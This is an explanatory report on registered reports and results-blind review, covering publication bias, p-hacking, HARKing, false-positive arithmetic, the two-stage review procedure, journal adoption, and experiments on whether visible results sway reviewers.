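# Registered reports and results-blind review: judging research on its design before the results are known

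## How rewarding results distorts research

A registered report is a research paper that a journal reviews and accepts based on its question and design, before any results exist. In results-blind review, the study may already be complete, but reviewers and editors decide on it without seeing the results. Both differ from the standard report, the usual route to publication, in which a journal reviews a finished paper once, with its results visible.

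Both practices respond to a complaint about researchers' incentives. Nosek and Lakens (2014) wrote in *Registered Reports*, the editorial to a journal issue made up entirely of replications registered in advance, that scientific culture treats novel and positive results as more publishable than replications and negative results. This gives researchers a reason to avoid negative results even when accuracy suffers. In this report, a positive result is one that researchers present as supporting the hypothesis they tested.

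### What a hypothesis test guarantees

*False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) describes an experiment with 20 undergraduates. Some listened to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" and the rest to an instrumental track, and everyone then gave their date of birth and their father's age. After an adjustment for father's age, the Beatles listeners were 20.1 years old on average and the others 21.5, a difference that passed the usual statistical test. A song cannot change anyone's date of birth. The three psychologists ran the experiment to show how easily a real study with honestly reported numbers can support a false claim.

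The researcher starts from a null hypothesis, here that the song makes no difference to age, and calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one if it were true. That frequency is the p-value, which was 0.040 in the song experiment, or 4 times in 100. The researcher compares it with a threshold fixed beforehand, called the significance level (α), which is usually 5% by convention. If the p-value is below α, the result counts as "statistically significant" and the researcher rejects the null hypothesis.

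A false positive occurs when a test rejects a null hypothesis that is true. The significance level limits how often this happens in the long run. At the conventional level of 0.05, about 5% of tests in which there is nothing to find will still come out significant. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size when the effect is real, and it rises with sample size.

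The share of significant results that are false can differ from the 5% error rate, because it also depends on statistical power and on how many of the tested hypotheses are true. In the online textbook chapter *Error control*, Lakens considers 200 studies with α at 5% and power at 80%, where half of the hypotheses are true. The 100 studies of real effects yield 80 true positives, and the other 100 yield 5 false positives. So 5 of the 85 significant results are false, a tolerable 6% or so. Suppose instead that only 20 of the 200 studies concern a real effect and that power is 25%. There are now 5 true positives and 9 false positives (5% of 180). For a reader who sees only the significant results, 9 of the 14 findings are false, or nearly two-thirds, even though every researcher kept to the 5% rule.

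### Publication bias, p-hacking and HARKing

Readers mostly see significant results because positive results are more likely to be submitted and published, a pattern called publication bias. If twenty laboratories each ran the song experiment once, honestly, one could expect to find a significant difference by luck. If only that laboratory wrote a paper, the literature would hold one study supporting the claim that music makes people younger and none against it. Editors and reviewers cause part of this bias, and authors cause part of it by not submitting null results. Among researchers in Springer Nature's survey *Challenges in publishing null results in a journal* who had null results they thought important to share but had not yet tried to publish, 69% feared that journals would be unlikely to accept them.

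P-hacking means trying several analyses within a single study and reporting one because it gave the wanted result. A researcher with the song data could adjust for father's age or leave it out. They could ask people how old they feel as well as when they were born, play a third song to some participants and later drop that group, or look at the data after 20 people and recruit more if the difference is not yet statistically significant. A specification is one complete set of choices about data, variables, model and settings, and even this small experiment has dozens of them.

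The choices are hard to police because most of them are defensible. Simmons and colleagues checked how researchers discarded implausibly fast responses in roughly 30 articles from one psychology journal, and found cut-offs of 100, 150, 200 and 300 milliseconds, among other rules. Lakens gives a more extreme example, a laboratory task that measures aggression by the noise blasts people choose to inflict on a competitor. Across 130 publications that used the task, researchers reported 157 ways of calculating the score. Researchers can p-hack without dishonest intent, because people who hope for a particular outcome are good at persuading themselves that the specification which delivers it was the right one all along.

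HARKing stands for "hypothesizing after the results are known". Kerr (1998), in *HARKing*, defined it as presenting a hypothesis based on one's results as though it had come before them. A researcher who found no overall effect of the song, but noticed that the women in the Beatles group were younger, might write an introduction that predicts an effect for women only. Stefan and Schönbrodt (2023), in *Big little lies*, explain that a HARKer changes the hypothesis to fit the data, whereas a p-hacker keeps the hypothesis and changes the analysis until the data fit. They concede that the distinction is blurred. The women-only result could count as either, depending on whether the author presents it as a prediction about women or as support for the original idea.

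### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

How much harm can a few extra analyses do? Suppose the null hypothesis is true and a researcher makes k independent attempts to reject it. Each attempt avoids a false positive with probability 1 − α. Because the attempts are independent, the probabilities multiply, and all k attempts avoid one with probability (1 − α)^k. The chance of at least one false positive is whatever remains:

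1 − (1 − α)^k

With α = 0.05 the results are as follows.

| Independent attempts (k) | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% |
| 5 | 22.6% |
| 10 | 40.1% |
| 20 | 64.2% |

A researcher who reports only the one success still writes "p < 0.05", and readers cannot tell from the paper that the true error rate was 23% or 64%.

Analyses of the same data are seldom independent, though. Someone who feels old probably is older, so a test on felt age and a test on real age tend to give the same result, and the second test raises the chance of a false positive by less than an independent test would. If all k tests are perfectly correlated, they are the same test and the chance stays at 5%. For correlations in between, researchers replace the product (1 − α)^k with the joint probability that none of the k tests is significant, which they usually calculate by computer.

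Simmons and colleagues simulated 15,000 datasets in which no effect existed. A researcher who could test either of two outcomes correlated at 0.5, or their average, got a false positive 9.5% of the time, compared with 14.3% for three independent tests. The gap was wider when a researcher repeatedly tested accumulating data. Someone who starts with 10 people per group and tests again after adding one person to each group, until there are 50 per group, runs up to 41 tests. The simulated false-positive rate was 22%, compared with 88% for 41 independent tests. But combining a choice of outcomes with options to add participants, adjust for gender and include a third condition raised the simulated rate to 61%, about what 18 independent tests would give.

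As Stefan and Schönbrodt stress, k counts the attempts a researcher would have been willing to make, not just those made before something worked. A researcher who was prepared to try ten times has the error rate of ten tries, even if the first try is significant. Larger samples do not solve this problem. In their simulations, when there was no effect, p-hacking succeeded about as often with 300 people per group as with 30. They also assumed that researchers try out specifications by hand, which kept k small, but this assumption fails once AI agents do the searching.

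### Goodhart's law

Rewarding results illustrates a general problem known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. FORRT's glossary entry *Goodhart's Law* quotes Marilyn Strathern's 1997 wording: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Sobkowicz (2026), in *Below the Surface*, treats p-hacking as a case of this law. Statistical significance was a useful measure because it was hard to obtain without a real effect. Once careers depend on it, researchers pursue significance itself, and its link to real effects weakens.

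A higher false-positive rate makes a significant result weaker evidence that an effect is real. The result multiplies the odds of a real effect by the ratio of power to the false-positive rate. At 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, that factor is 16, which raises a 50% probability to 94%, matching the 80 true positives out of 85 in Lakens's example. At a false-positive rate of 61%, the factor cannot exceed about 1.6 even if the test never misses a real effect, so a 50% probability rises to 62% at most. The paper looks the same in both cases. Publication bias weakens the evidence further, because when a journal prints only positive results, readers learn nothing from the fact that a paper in it reports one.

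Publication incentives can distort research even when no researcher intends it. *Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (2023) describes, and sets out to replicate, a simulation by Smaldino and McElreath in which laboratories compete and selection favours those that publish more. In the original simulation, methods deteriorated and false discoveries multiplied.

P-hacking can, however, sometimes make published effects less exaggerated on average. In *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?*, Cai, Pernoud and Xu (2026) distinguish "fast" p-hacking, such as rerunning a whole experiment until it works, from "slow" p-hacking, which uses small adjustments to make a nearly significant result significant. In their model, fast p-hacking always inflates the average published effect further. Slow p-hacking can reduce the inflation when journals select very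 strongly for significant results, probably because the adjusted results fall just past the threshold and pull down an average that would otherwise include only the luckiest, largest estimates. Applying the model to published data, they estimate that p-hacking may have offset as much as 54% of the selection bias in research on behavioural nudges, while adding 27% to it in research on development aid. They note that this does not justify p-hacking, since a less inflated average does not reduce the surplus of false positives.

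### How strong the selection is

The best measure of the filter's strength across a discipline comes from political science. Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026), in *It must be very hard to publish null results*, used a language model to classify 101,475 articles published in 156 journals from 2010 to 2024, after checking the model against a sample coded by graduate students and adjudicated by professors. Of the 39,820 articles that used statistical inference, 1.7% reported only null findings in their abstracts, and 94% reported at least one non-null finding. The share of null-only papers barely changed over the fifteen years, even as sharing data and code became far more common.

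Briggs and colleagues calculated that 1.7% is far below what would be expected without selection. They put average power in the field at 25%, based on earlier work by two of them and others, and assumed, generously, that three-quarters of the hypotheses political scientists test are true. A given test then comes out null with probability 1 − (0.75 × 0.25) − (0.25 × 0.05) = 0.80, and a study with five independent tests finds only nulls with probability 0.80^5, or about 33%. Even if power were 50% and half of the hypotheses were true, the figure would be around 20%. On their main assumptions, a study whose five tests all come out null has roughly a 4% chance of being published with any null result in its abstract. They conclude that significant results are one to two orders of magnitude more likely to enter the published record than null ones.

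The exact multiple depends on guesses about power and about how many tests lie behind an abstract, and some null results surely appear in the body of a paper but not in its abstract. A non-null finding is also not quite the same as a positive result, since it may contradict what the researchers expected. And the count combines the effects of p-hacking, unsubmitted papers and rejections by editors, so it can't show how much each contributes. Still, it is hard to think of assumptions that would reduce an expected 20 or 30% to less than 2% without a lot of selection at some stage.

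### What each remedy can reach

Researchers have three main ways to counter this distortion. Preregistration means making a dated record of the hypotheses, methods and analyses before anyone knows the results, with no promise of publication. A registered report adds peer review of that plan and a journal's promise to publish whatever the result, provided the authors follow the plan and the study meets agreed quality checks. Results-blind review withholds the results from the people who decide on publication, even if they already exist.

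Preregistration helps address p-hacking and HARKing because readers can compare the paper with the plan. It also lets them tell confirmatory analysis, which tests a claim fixed in advance, from exploratory analysis, which looks for claims to test later. But it works only to the extent that the plan is exact and someone makes the comparison. Stefan and Schönbrodt point out that a plan that names a regression but omits the rule for outliers leaves p-hacking possible. Preregistration does little about publication bias. A researcher can preregister the song experiment, leave the null result unpublished and run the experiment again, which Cai and colleagues give as their leading example of fast p-hacking. In the political science data, 6.3% of preregistered papers reported only nulls, more than three times the overall share but still very few. People who choose to preregister may also differ from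 their colleagues in other ways.

A registered report addresses all three practices within the accepted study. The authors no longer need a positive result to get published, and reviewers check the finished paper against the plan. Authors can still include exploratory analyses if they label them as such. The format does not guarantee a correct result. Nosek and Lakens note that even well-powered designs can produce false positives or miss effects.

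Results-blind review limits bias among editors and reviewers. Reviewers who know the outcome can always find a flaw in a study whose result they dislike, which Nosek and Lakens call "critiquing after the results are known", and hiding the outcome prevents this. But if the study is already finished, the authors may have run twenty specifications or rewritten their hypothesis before submitting, and reviewers can't tell from the masked manuscript. Results-blind review also doesn't reach studies that researchers never submit.

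Disclosure rules, advance plans and hiding results from reviewers do not prevent fabrication. Simmons and colleagues admitted that the disclosure rules they proposed would not help against wilful deception. A researcher willing to invent twenty dates of birth can also register the comparison, get the design accepted and then supply made-up numbers that follow the plan exactly.

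## How a registered report works, from proposal to publication

A registered report goes through peer review twice. At Stage 1, reviewers judge the plan before the study begins. If they are satisfied, the journal conditionally promises to publish the paper, which is known as in-principle acceptance. At Stage 2, reviewers compare the finished paper with the plan. *Improving research on developmental psychopathology with Registered Reports* (Syed and Frankenhuis, 2025) compares the procedure to an American doctorate, in which a committee approves the student's proposal and the student earns the degree by carrying it out competently, regardless of what the study finds.

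### Origin and spread

The psychologist Robert Rosenthal proposed in 1966 that journals judge research by its procedures alone. The European Journal of Parapsychology published registered reports for 17 years before dropping them in 1992. In 2013, the neuropsychology journal Cortex became the first to offer the present format as an article type. Cortex published its first example in 2015, after two other psychology journals had published theirs.

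Hardwicke and Ioannidis (2018), in *Mapping the Universe of Registered Reports*, counted 91 journals that had adopted the format by February 2018. Chambers and Tzavella (2021) listed 288, but 75 had offered it only in a special issue or had not yet published a policy, so 213 had a permanent option. That figure was 278 by July 2023, according to *Registered report adoption in academic journals*, still a tiny share of all journals. Syed and Frankenhuis put the total at over 300 in September 2025, most of them in psychology.

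Far fewer authors use the format than these numbers suggest. Baldwin (2023), in *Misaligned incentives in mental health research*, gives a total of just over 600 completed registered reports, or about two per journal. Cortex is an exception. Binney, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Practical routes to preregistration*, found that registered reports made up about 10% of the research articles it accepted from 2018 to 2022. In the life sciences even simple preregistration remains uncommon, as Amaral, Carneiro and colleagues (2026) note in *When and how is preregistration in experimental biology worth the effort?*

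### What the Stage 1 manuscript contains

A Stage 1 manuscript resembles the first half of an ordinary paper, but it is written in the future tense and in much more detail. It sets out the research question and the reasons for asking it, any hypotheses, the procedure, the rules for excluding data, the sample size, the analysis and any pilot data. Chambers and Tzavella advise authors to link these parts explicitly, often in a table. Each hypothesis needs its own sampling plan and statistical test, and the authors must state in advance what they will conclude from each possible outcome.

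Journals differ in how large a sample they require. Cortex requires 90% power at a significance level of 2% for every hypothesis, or comparably strong evidence from Bayesian methods, whereas Royal Society Open Science sets no minimum. Binney and colleagues explain that authors often base their sample-size calculations on the smallest effect that would matter in theory or practice, rather than on published effect sizes, which publication bias may have inflated.

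Authors may describe the analysis in words, preferably with code, but an expert should be able to reproduce every step from raw data to conclusion. If they can't foresee every choice, they can use pilot data to narrow the options, or leave some decisions to an analyst who doesn't know which data belong to which condition.

The manuscript should also include outcome-neutral quality checks where the design allows them. These test whether the study can answer its question, and they must not depend on whether the hypothesis is true. A common type is the positive control, in which researchers confirm that their method detects something known to be present. PCI Registered Reports' *Guide for Recommenders* gives the example of a 1993 study that used the Galileo spacecraft to search for signs of life on Earth. If the instruments had missed life on Earth, failing to detect it elsewhere would have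 been little evidence of its absence.

### One hypothesis and its decision rule

Suppose the researchers behind the song experiment want to test an effect a song could plausibly have, which is to change how old people feel. They predict that people who hear "When I'm Sixty-Four" will report a higher felt age (the age they feel minus their actual age) than people who hear an instrumental track. They decide that the smallest difference worth detecting is 0.3 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary).

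For a comparison of two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is approximately

n = 2 × (z₁ + z₂)² / d²

where d is the smallest effect of interest in standard deviations, z₁ depends on the significance level and z₂ on the power. At the conventional 5% level and 80% power, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84, so each group needs about 175 people. Under the Cortex rule the values are 2.33 and 1.28, and each group needs about 290, or two-thirds more. In return, a significant result multiplies the odds of a real effect by 45 (0.90 divided by 0.02) instead of 16.

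A non-significant result would not by itself show that the song has no effect. The researchers therefore add an equivalence test to check whether the data can rule out a difference as large as 0.3 in either direction. If the song does nothing, the test would rule out such a difference only about 88% of the time with 290 people per group. A reviewer might ask for 305 per group, which would raise the figure to 90%. The plan sets both tests at the 2% level and specifies the following verdicts.

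| Felt age in the song group minus felt age in the other group, in standard deviations | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| More than 0.19 | Supports the hypothesis |
| Between −0.13 and 0.13 | Contradicts it: any effect is smaller than 0.3 |
| Less than −0.19 | Contradicts it: the song makes people feel younger |
| Anything else | Inconclusive |

The plan also rules out the choices that produced the original false positive. The researchers will exclude only people who report that the sound failed, and will not run any tests until each group has 305 usable participants. They will not play a third song or adjust for father's age. As a quality check, at least 90% of participants must correctly pick out the track they heard from a list. If the difference is 0.16, the researchers must report it as inconclusive, even if it looks like a trend in the right direction.

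### Stage 1 review and in-principle acceptance

An editor first screens the manuscript and may reject it or return it for more work. Reviewers then assess whether the question is scientifically valid, the hypotheses are plausible, and the methods are sound and feasible. They also check whether the plan is detailed enough to replicate and to prevent undisclosed flexibility, and whether the quality checks are sufficient. Because nobody has run the study yet, reviewers can still improve it. They often propose changes, and when these conflict, the editor has to help the authors choose.

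Journals disagree on whether reviewers should also judge how important the question is. PCI Registered Reports, a free review platform run by researchers, forbids it. Many journals allow it, which leaves room for a different kind of bias. In their 2014 editorial *Registered Reports*, Nosek and Lakens describe reviewers who dismissed a proposed replication as unimportant because insiders like them already knew the original result was unreliable. Nobody had published that knowledge, and the replication would have done so.

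After in-principle acceptance, the authors or the platform register the plan with a date in a repository, either publicly or under a temporary embargo. Without this step, readers have to trust that reviewers checked the final paper against the plan. When Cortex launched the format, it did not require authors to make their plans public, and other journals copied this policy. In 2018, only half of the journals that offered registered reports as a permanent option required a public plan. By 2021, 87% of them either required one or published the plan as a separate article, though Chambers and Tzavella caution that a written policy does not guarantee compliance.

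### Changing the plan, or abandoning it

Authors who need to depart from the plan, for example because equipment breaks or recruitment falls short, should contact the editor at once. PCI Registered Reports requires them to do so before data collection ends, and its editors ask whether the change makes selective reporting more likely. Replacing broken headphones halfway through the song experiment would carry little risk if nobody had looked at the answers, but changing the exclusion rule after looking at them would be very risky. Editors can approve minor changes themselves, and the authors then disclose them in the final paper. If a change is substantial, the plan goes back to Stage 1.

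Editors sometimes allow changes to an accepted plan. After Baldwin received in-principle acceptance for one study, she lost access to the dataset it relied on. She wrote a new plan around a similar dataset, and the journal had it reviewed and accepted it. In the journal issue that Nosek and Lakens edited, however, two teams submitted far smaller samples than they had registered, and the editors made them collect more data before accepting the papers. Syed and Frankenhuis find editors generally sympathetic to requests for changes, but know of no research on how editors handle them.

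Authors can withdraw after in-principle acceptance and submit the work elsewhere as a standard report, so a team could withdraw because it disliked the result. Some journals therefore require a public record of the withdrawal, so that readers at least know the study existed. *Registered Report Guidelines*, from the journal Politics and the Life Sciences (PLS), requires authors to agree at Stage 1 that if they withdraw after in-principle acceptance, they will supply a short summary of the study, which the journal publishes as a "Withdrawn Registration".

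### Stage 2

The authors add their results and discussion to the approved text and send the paper back, to the same reviewers where possible. They must not change the introduction and hypotheses except to adjust tense and correct errors, and they mark every change. They save discussion of any relevant work that has appeared since acceptance for the end of the paper, so that this work cannot change the reasons given for doing the study.

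An editor can reject the paper only for a failing in one of five areas:

- The data fail a crucial quality check so badly that they cannot answer the question.
- The authors have changed the rationale or the hypotheses.
- They have departed from the approved procedure without permission.
- They have added exploratory analyses that are unsound or unjustified.
- Their conclusions go beyond the evidence.

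Authors can usually fix the last two by revising. A null or dull result is not a ground for rejection. The checks have to be outcome-neutral because of the first item. If the song experiment counted as valid only when the song group felt older, a reviewer could reject every null result as a failed experiment.

Reviewers sometimes try to reopen the design anyway. PCI Registered Reports describes a case at a journal where a reviewer who had approved the plan recommended rejection at Stage 2 over what they saw as a flaw that everyone had missed. The authors disagreed and answered the point in their discussion section. In another case, a reviewer found the results of the planned analyses unconvincing and demanded a complex series of extra ones. Editors can insist on extra analyses only if the authors' conclusions would lack support without them. The drawback of protecting approved designs is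 that a study with a real design fault will normally still be published unless the authors agree that the fault is serious.

Authors may add any number of exploratory analyses under a separate heading. If the song researchers noticed that only women felt older, they could report it as an idea for a later study, but they could not base their main conclusion on it or report it alone in the abstract. Authors must also report every planned analysis. They may omit one only if they, the reviewers and the editor all agree that it was logically mistaken, and the paper must still mention it and explain the omission.

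### What the rejection rates show

Chambers and Tzavella report that Cortex rejects about 90% of ordinary papers, but about 10% of registered reports at Stage 1 and none at Stage 2. Chambers edits registered reports at Cortex and co-founded PCI Registered Reports, so he has direct access to the records but is also an advocate of the format.

The gap is probably much narrower than it looks. PCI Registered Reports gives the same 10% figure for several major journals, but specifies that it covers only manuscripts that passed the initial screening. *Registered Reports*, the policy page of the journal Global Environmental Psychology, states that editors turn away many submissions before review, often with an invitation to try again. The rate depends heavily on which submissions are counted. For the journal issue they edited, Nosek and Lakens received 36 preliminary proposals, invited 24 full ones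 and accepted 14, so 42% of the full proposals and 61% of the preliminary ones did not lead to acceptance.

Authors who choose the format may also plan more carefully, and reviewers can fix a weak design at Stage 1 that would get a finished paper rejected. So the Cortex figures don't show that switching formats would cut an ordinary author's risk of rejection from 90% to 10%. The zero rejection rate at Stage 2 is more informative because it suggests that editors keep their promise, but it leaves out studies that authors withdrew or never finished.

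### Existing data, linked studies and other variants

Authors who want to analyse existing data can still submit a registered report if they declare how much they already know. PCI Registered Reports distinguishes six levels of protection against bias.

| Level | The authors' position before in-principle acceptance |
|---|---|
| 6 | The data do not exist yet |
| 5 | The data exist, but the authors cannot obtain them |
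| 4 | The authors could obtain the data but certify that they have not |
| 3 | The authors hold the data but certify that they have not looked at any of them |
| 2 | The authors have seen some of the data, but not enough of the key variables to answer the question |
| 1 | The authors have seen the key variables but have not run the planned analyses |

At the two lowest levels, authors must take extra precautions, such as using a much stricter significance threshold. Levels 1 to 4 depend largely on trusting the authors, and Binney and colleagues acknowledge an argument for reserving the name "registered report" for levels 5 and 6. Reviewers decide without seeing the results even at the lowest level.

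A large project can produce several papers from one Stage 1 plan, provided the authors specify beforehand which parts will become separate papers. This stops them from dividing up the work later to suit the results. The whole plan becomes public when the first finished paper arrives, so readers can see which parts are still missing.

Authors can also have the review done outside a journal. PCI Registered Reports runs both stages itself and publishes the reviews of papers it accepts. Its partner journals, which it calls "PCI RR-friendly", then publish an accepted paper without further review if it falls within their scope and meets their standards of evidence and bias control. Authors therefore don't have to commit to a journal before knowing the results, which Chambers (2021) listed as a drawback of the format. On a Cardiff University feedback site, also called *Registered Reports*, 24 of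 37 authors who had used the platform said it had improved their opinion of the format and 3 said it had worsened their opinion, though authors with strong views may have been the most likely to respond.

Funders can join the Stage 1 review, so that one round of reviewing covers both the grant and the paper. The first partnership of this kind began in 2017. In July 2025, PCI Registered Reports advertised a partnership with the Society for the Improvement of Psychological Science. It offered successful authors in-principle acceptance and, at the same time, up to $2,000, which is enough for an online survey but not for a clinical study.

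Other variants change who publishes the paper or what reviewers may consider. F1000Research posts the Stage 1 manuscript almost immediately and reviews it in public. If the study fails review, the journal still publishes it, but without the registered report label. JMIR Publications reviews the plan in one journal and lets authors take the finished paper to any of 26 others. Royal Society Open Science promises to publish any methodologically sound replication of a study it has published, even if reviewers think the original was flawed or unimportant. It will also consider completed replications, with the results hidden from reviewers.

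### The costs, and how advocates answer them

The most obvious drawback is delay. Chambers and Tzavella say Stage 1 review typically delays the start of research by several months, which is hard on people with short contracts or expiring grants. PCI Registered Reports estimates four to six weeks for the first round alone. It also offers scheduled review, in which authors submit a one-page summary, the editor books reviewers for a particular week at least six weeks ahead, and the authors write the full manuscript in the meantime.

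Review can go much faster when reviewers make it a priority. During the COVID-19 pandemic, nearly 900 scientists volunteered to review plans for related research within a day or two. Across 17 submissions to Royal Society Open Science, Stage 1 review took 15 days on average, not counting the time authors spent on revisions. Reviewers probably would not sustain this pace outside an emergency.

Advocates reply that authors recover the time later, because they no longer have to submit a finished paper to one journal after another until its results are accepted. This is plausible, but Syed and Frankenhuis concede that there are no good data on total time to publication, partly because it is hard to choose ordinary papers for a fair comparison. Early-career researchers do not seem to avoid registered reports. They were first authors on 77% of 141 registered reports submitted to four journals,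 although they are also first authors on most ordinary papers at Cortex.

Sample size can be a greater obstacle than time. Binney and colleagues found that nearly half of the 145 standard reports Cortex accepted in 2022 studied people with neuropsychological conditions, but only one of the 62 registered reports it accepted from 2018 to 2022 did. Such patients are scarce, and a clinical ethics committee may refuse a design that tests more of them than it thinks necessary. The committee and the journal may each insist on approving an exact plan, so a change requested by one has to go back to the other. Some journals have responded by relaxing their power requirements or by letting authors start collecting data during Stage 1 review, at a lower level of bias control.

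The loss of freedom is harder to fix. A neuropsychologist who examines a patient with an unusual injury often invents the next test in response to the last one, which no plan written beforehand can capture. Binney and colleagues suggest registering predictions about patients whose condition is stable, or planning a series of similar cases. Syed and Frankenhuis accept that a registered report may be the wrong format for work that is exploratory throughout.

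## Reviewing finished studies with the results hidden

Researchers who have finished a study can no longer submit its plan for Stage 1 review, but they can still ask for results-blind review. They first submit only the introduction and methods, then add the rest if the editor provisionally accepts the paper. The journal BMC Psychology, which offered this option from 2016 to 2020, then had reviewers read the complete paper to check that the results and conclusions did not depart from the question and methods without good reason.

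Some journals call the procedure results-free review. The similar phrase "pre-results review", which economists use, means a registered report.

### What to remove, and how results leak

Suppose the researchers had run the felt-age experiment before they approached a journal. They would have to cut the results, the discussion and every table or figure that shows an outcome, and end the abstract after the methods. They would also have to replace a title such as "A Beatles song makes listeners feel older".

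Hints about the results are harder to remove from the introduction and methods, because the authors wrote them knowing how the study came out. If they mention recruiting a second sample "to confirm the effect", reviewers learn that the first sample showed one. A long defence of the sample size hints at a null result. If the introduction predicts an effect in women only, reviewers may suspect that the authors found it only in women.

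Reviewers can also come across the results elsewhere. Findley, Jensen and colleagues (2016), in *Can Results-Free Review Reduce Publication Bias?*, describe a special issue they edited for the journal Comparative Political Studies. Researchers submitting finished studies had to document that they had not posted or circulated their results where a reviewer could see them. This rule made it harder to improve papers by presenting them and sharing drafts, as political scientists normally do. The editors found some submissions less mature than the journal's usual ones.

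The journal Replication Research, by contrast, offers results-blind review for papers that are already public. According to its *Submissions* page as of November 2026, authors can request this review for reproductions, which are reanalyses of an earlier study's data. All authors must post a preprint before they submit, and they must normally link their data and code in the manuscript. A curious reviewer could therefore find the results with a quick search or by running the code.

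Reviewers may still guess at the results of a perfectly masked manuscript. Findley and colleagues worry that authors will use the format to submit old null results, and that reviewers will come to expect a null result in every masked paper. A journal could avoid this by masking all its submissions, but the schemes so far have been voluntary.

### Do visible results sway reviewers?

The case for hiding results rests on experiments in which reviewers judge identical methods attached to different results. In an early example, *Publication Prejudices* (Mahoney, 1977), 75 guest reviewers of a behaviourist psychology journal were approached and 67 returned reviews. The manuscript described an invented study of whether rewarding children for an activity undermines their interest in it, as critics of behaviourism claimed. All the reviewers read the same introduction and methods, but the results differed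 between groups, and one group saw none. The manuscript also contained an unintended mistake, since it claimed to divide eight children into groups of three.

| Version of the manuscript | Rating of the methods (0 to 6) | Recommendation (0 = reject, 6 = accept) | Reviewers who noticed the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results favour behaviourism | 4.2 | 3.2 | 25% |
| Results contradict behaviourism | 2.4 | 1.8 | 71% |
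| No results | 3.4 | 3.4 | 36% |
| Mixed results, favourable discussion | 2.5 | 0.5 | 54% |
| Mixed results, unfavourable discussion | 2.7 | 1.4 | 29% |

Reviewers who saw no results were about as generous as those who saw welcome ones. That supports hiding results, though Mahoney had told them that the editor would evaluate the missing parts separately, so they may have felt that their verdict was only part of the decision. No group had more than 15 reviewers. The unwelcome results also contradicted what the reviewers believed rather than being null, so the experiment shows a preference for findings that fit reviewers' beliefs more than for significant ones.

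*Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary by the European Association of Science Editors, describes a randomised trial in which Emerson and colleagues (2010) tested whether reviewers prefer positive outcomes. They wrote two versions of a paper about an invented, well-designed medical trial. The versions differed only in whether the main finding was positive or showed no difference. In 2008 and 2009 they randomly assigned one version to each of 238 reviewers at two orthopaedics journals, and 210 returned reviews. Of those who read the positive version, 97.3% recommended publication, compared with 80.0% for the no-difference version. A null result therefore made reviewers about seven times as likely to withhold a recommendation. Reviewers of the no-difference version also scored the methods lower (7.53 against 8.24), although the methods sections were identical.

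Reviewers have some reason to be warier of null results. Button, Bal and colleagues (2016), in *Preventing the ends from justifying the means*, note that a small sample or a noisy measure can easily hide a real effect, so a null result from a weak study tells readers little. Authors with a significant result can say they found it despite those weaknesses, but this is a poor defence, since low power also makes a significant result more likely to be false. Concern about weak studies also can't explain why the same methods section earned different scores.

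Hiding results may remove some useful suspicion along with the bias. Emerson and colleagues planted errors in both versions, and reviewers found an average of 0.85 in the no-difference version and 0.41 in the positive one. Mahoney's reviewers likewise noticed his mistake most often when they disliked the results. Those who saw no results noticed it about half as often, although they also had less chance to, because the results section contained a second clue.

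Not every study finds a preference for positive results. *Publication bias in editorial decision making* followed real medical manuscripts and, after adjusting for quality and other characteristics, put the odds of publication for positive studies at 1.30 times those for negative ones. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.87 to 1.96, so the data fit anything from slightly lower odds for positive studies to nearly doubled odds. Authors may also have submitted only their strongest negative studies.

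In *The effect of manuscript characteristics on quality assessment of scientific manuscripts* (Augusteijn, Wicherts and colleagues, 2026), 687 academics and 113 students rated the quality of a study from its abstract. Statistical significance made no detectable difference to the ratings, while a larger sample raised them slightly. But rating an abstract differs from recommending a paper, and the "non-significant" version still reported a significant difference between men and women before the null main result. The paper also cites an experiment by Atkinson and colleagues in which reviewers were three times less likely to reject a manuscript with a significant result. Reviewers who rejected manuscripts with non-significant results often believed they had done so because of the design. Asking reviewers about their preference won't reveal much if they don't notice it themselves.

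### What happened when journals tried it

The Comparative Political Studies issue received 19 submissions. One author withdrew, the editors rejected eight without review, and ten went to reviewers. Three received invitations to revise, and the journal accepted all three before anyone on the editorial side had seen a result. Of the reviewers invited, 37% declined, compared with the journal's usual 47%.

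However, the issue provides little evidence about reviewing finished work. Two of the three teams collected their data only after review, and the third had data but had not analysed them, so the journal in effect published three registered reports. One of them, an experiment on whether images of rulers increase support for the regime in the United Arab Emirates, had a null main finding.

Findley and colleagues thought the reviews were better than usual, with more attention to theory, local context and the link between theory and design. Reviewers also caught authors who proposed a long list of hypotheses so that at least one was bound to succeed. The editors acknowledged that they had no comparison group. They were troubled by how reviewers treated possible null results. Many reviewers asked whether a null result would advance the debate, and for many of the rejected papers they concluded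 that it would not. Hiding the results had not removed the preference for positive ones, because reviewers could still reject a study for the null result it might produce.

The four editors disagreed about the consequences. To pass such a review, authors may choose questions where any answer is interesting, such as a test between two established theories. Some editors welcomed this steady, cumulative work, while others feared it would discourage ambitious new theories. Ansell and Samuels, the journal's regular editors, subtitled their response in the same issue "A Cautionary Note" (Ansell and Samuels (2016), in *Journal Editors and "Results-Free" Research*).

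BMC Psychology came closer to testing the method on finished studies. Its publisher, BioMed Central, planned to try the procedure on ten manuscripts and then randomly assign willing authors to results-free or normal review. Button, Clark and colleagues gave interim results from the feasibility phase in *Feasibility of a Randomized Controlled Trial Comparing Results-Blind Peer Review vs Standard*. Of 50 submissions, 14 (28%) had opted in. Of the six that had received a first decision, two were provisionally accepted, three needed revision, and one was rejected with an invitation to resubmit. First decisions took 46 days on average, against 82 for the journal's standard submissions. The team concluded that the procedure was feasible and no worse than normal review. Six self-selected manuscripts can't support a much stronger conclusion. The journal has since closed the trial and returned to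 open review.

The Journal of Development Economics has had more success, but with a different kind of review. *Pre-results Review at the Journal of Development Economics*, from the Berkeley Initiative for Transparency in the Social Sciences, limits the track to projects whose authors have not yet collected or accessed the data. In a progress report of the same name, Foster, Karlan and colleagues counted 46 submissions by July 2019. Editors had accepted 5, rejected 25 and not yet decided on 16. The acceptance rate among decided papers was therefore 17%, compared with 6 to 8% on the ordinary track. The final rate may have been higher, since acceptances took 136 days on average and rejections took 57, so the undecided papers probably included a disproportionate share of eventual acceptances.

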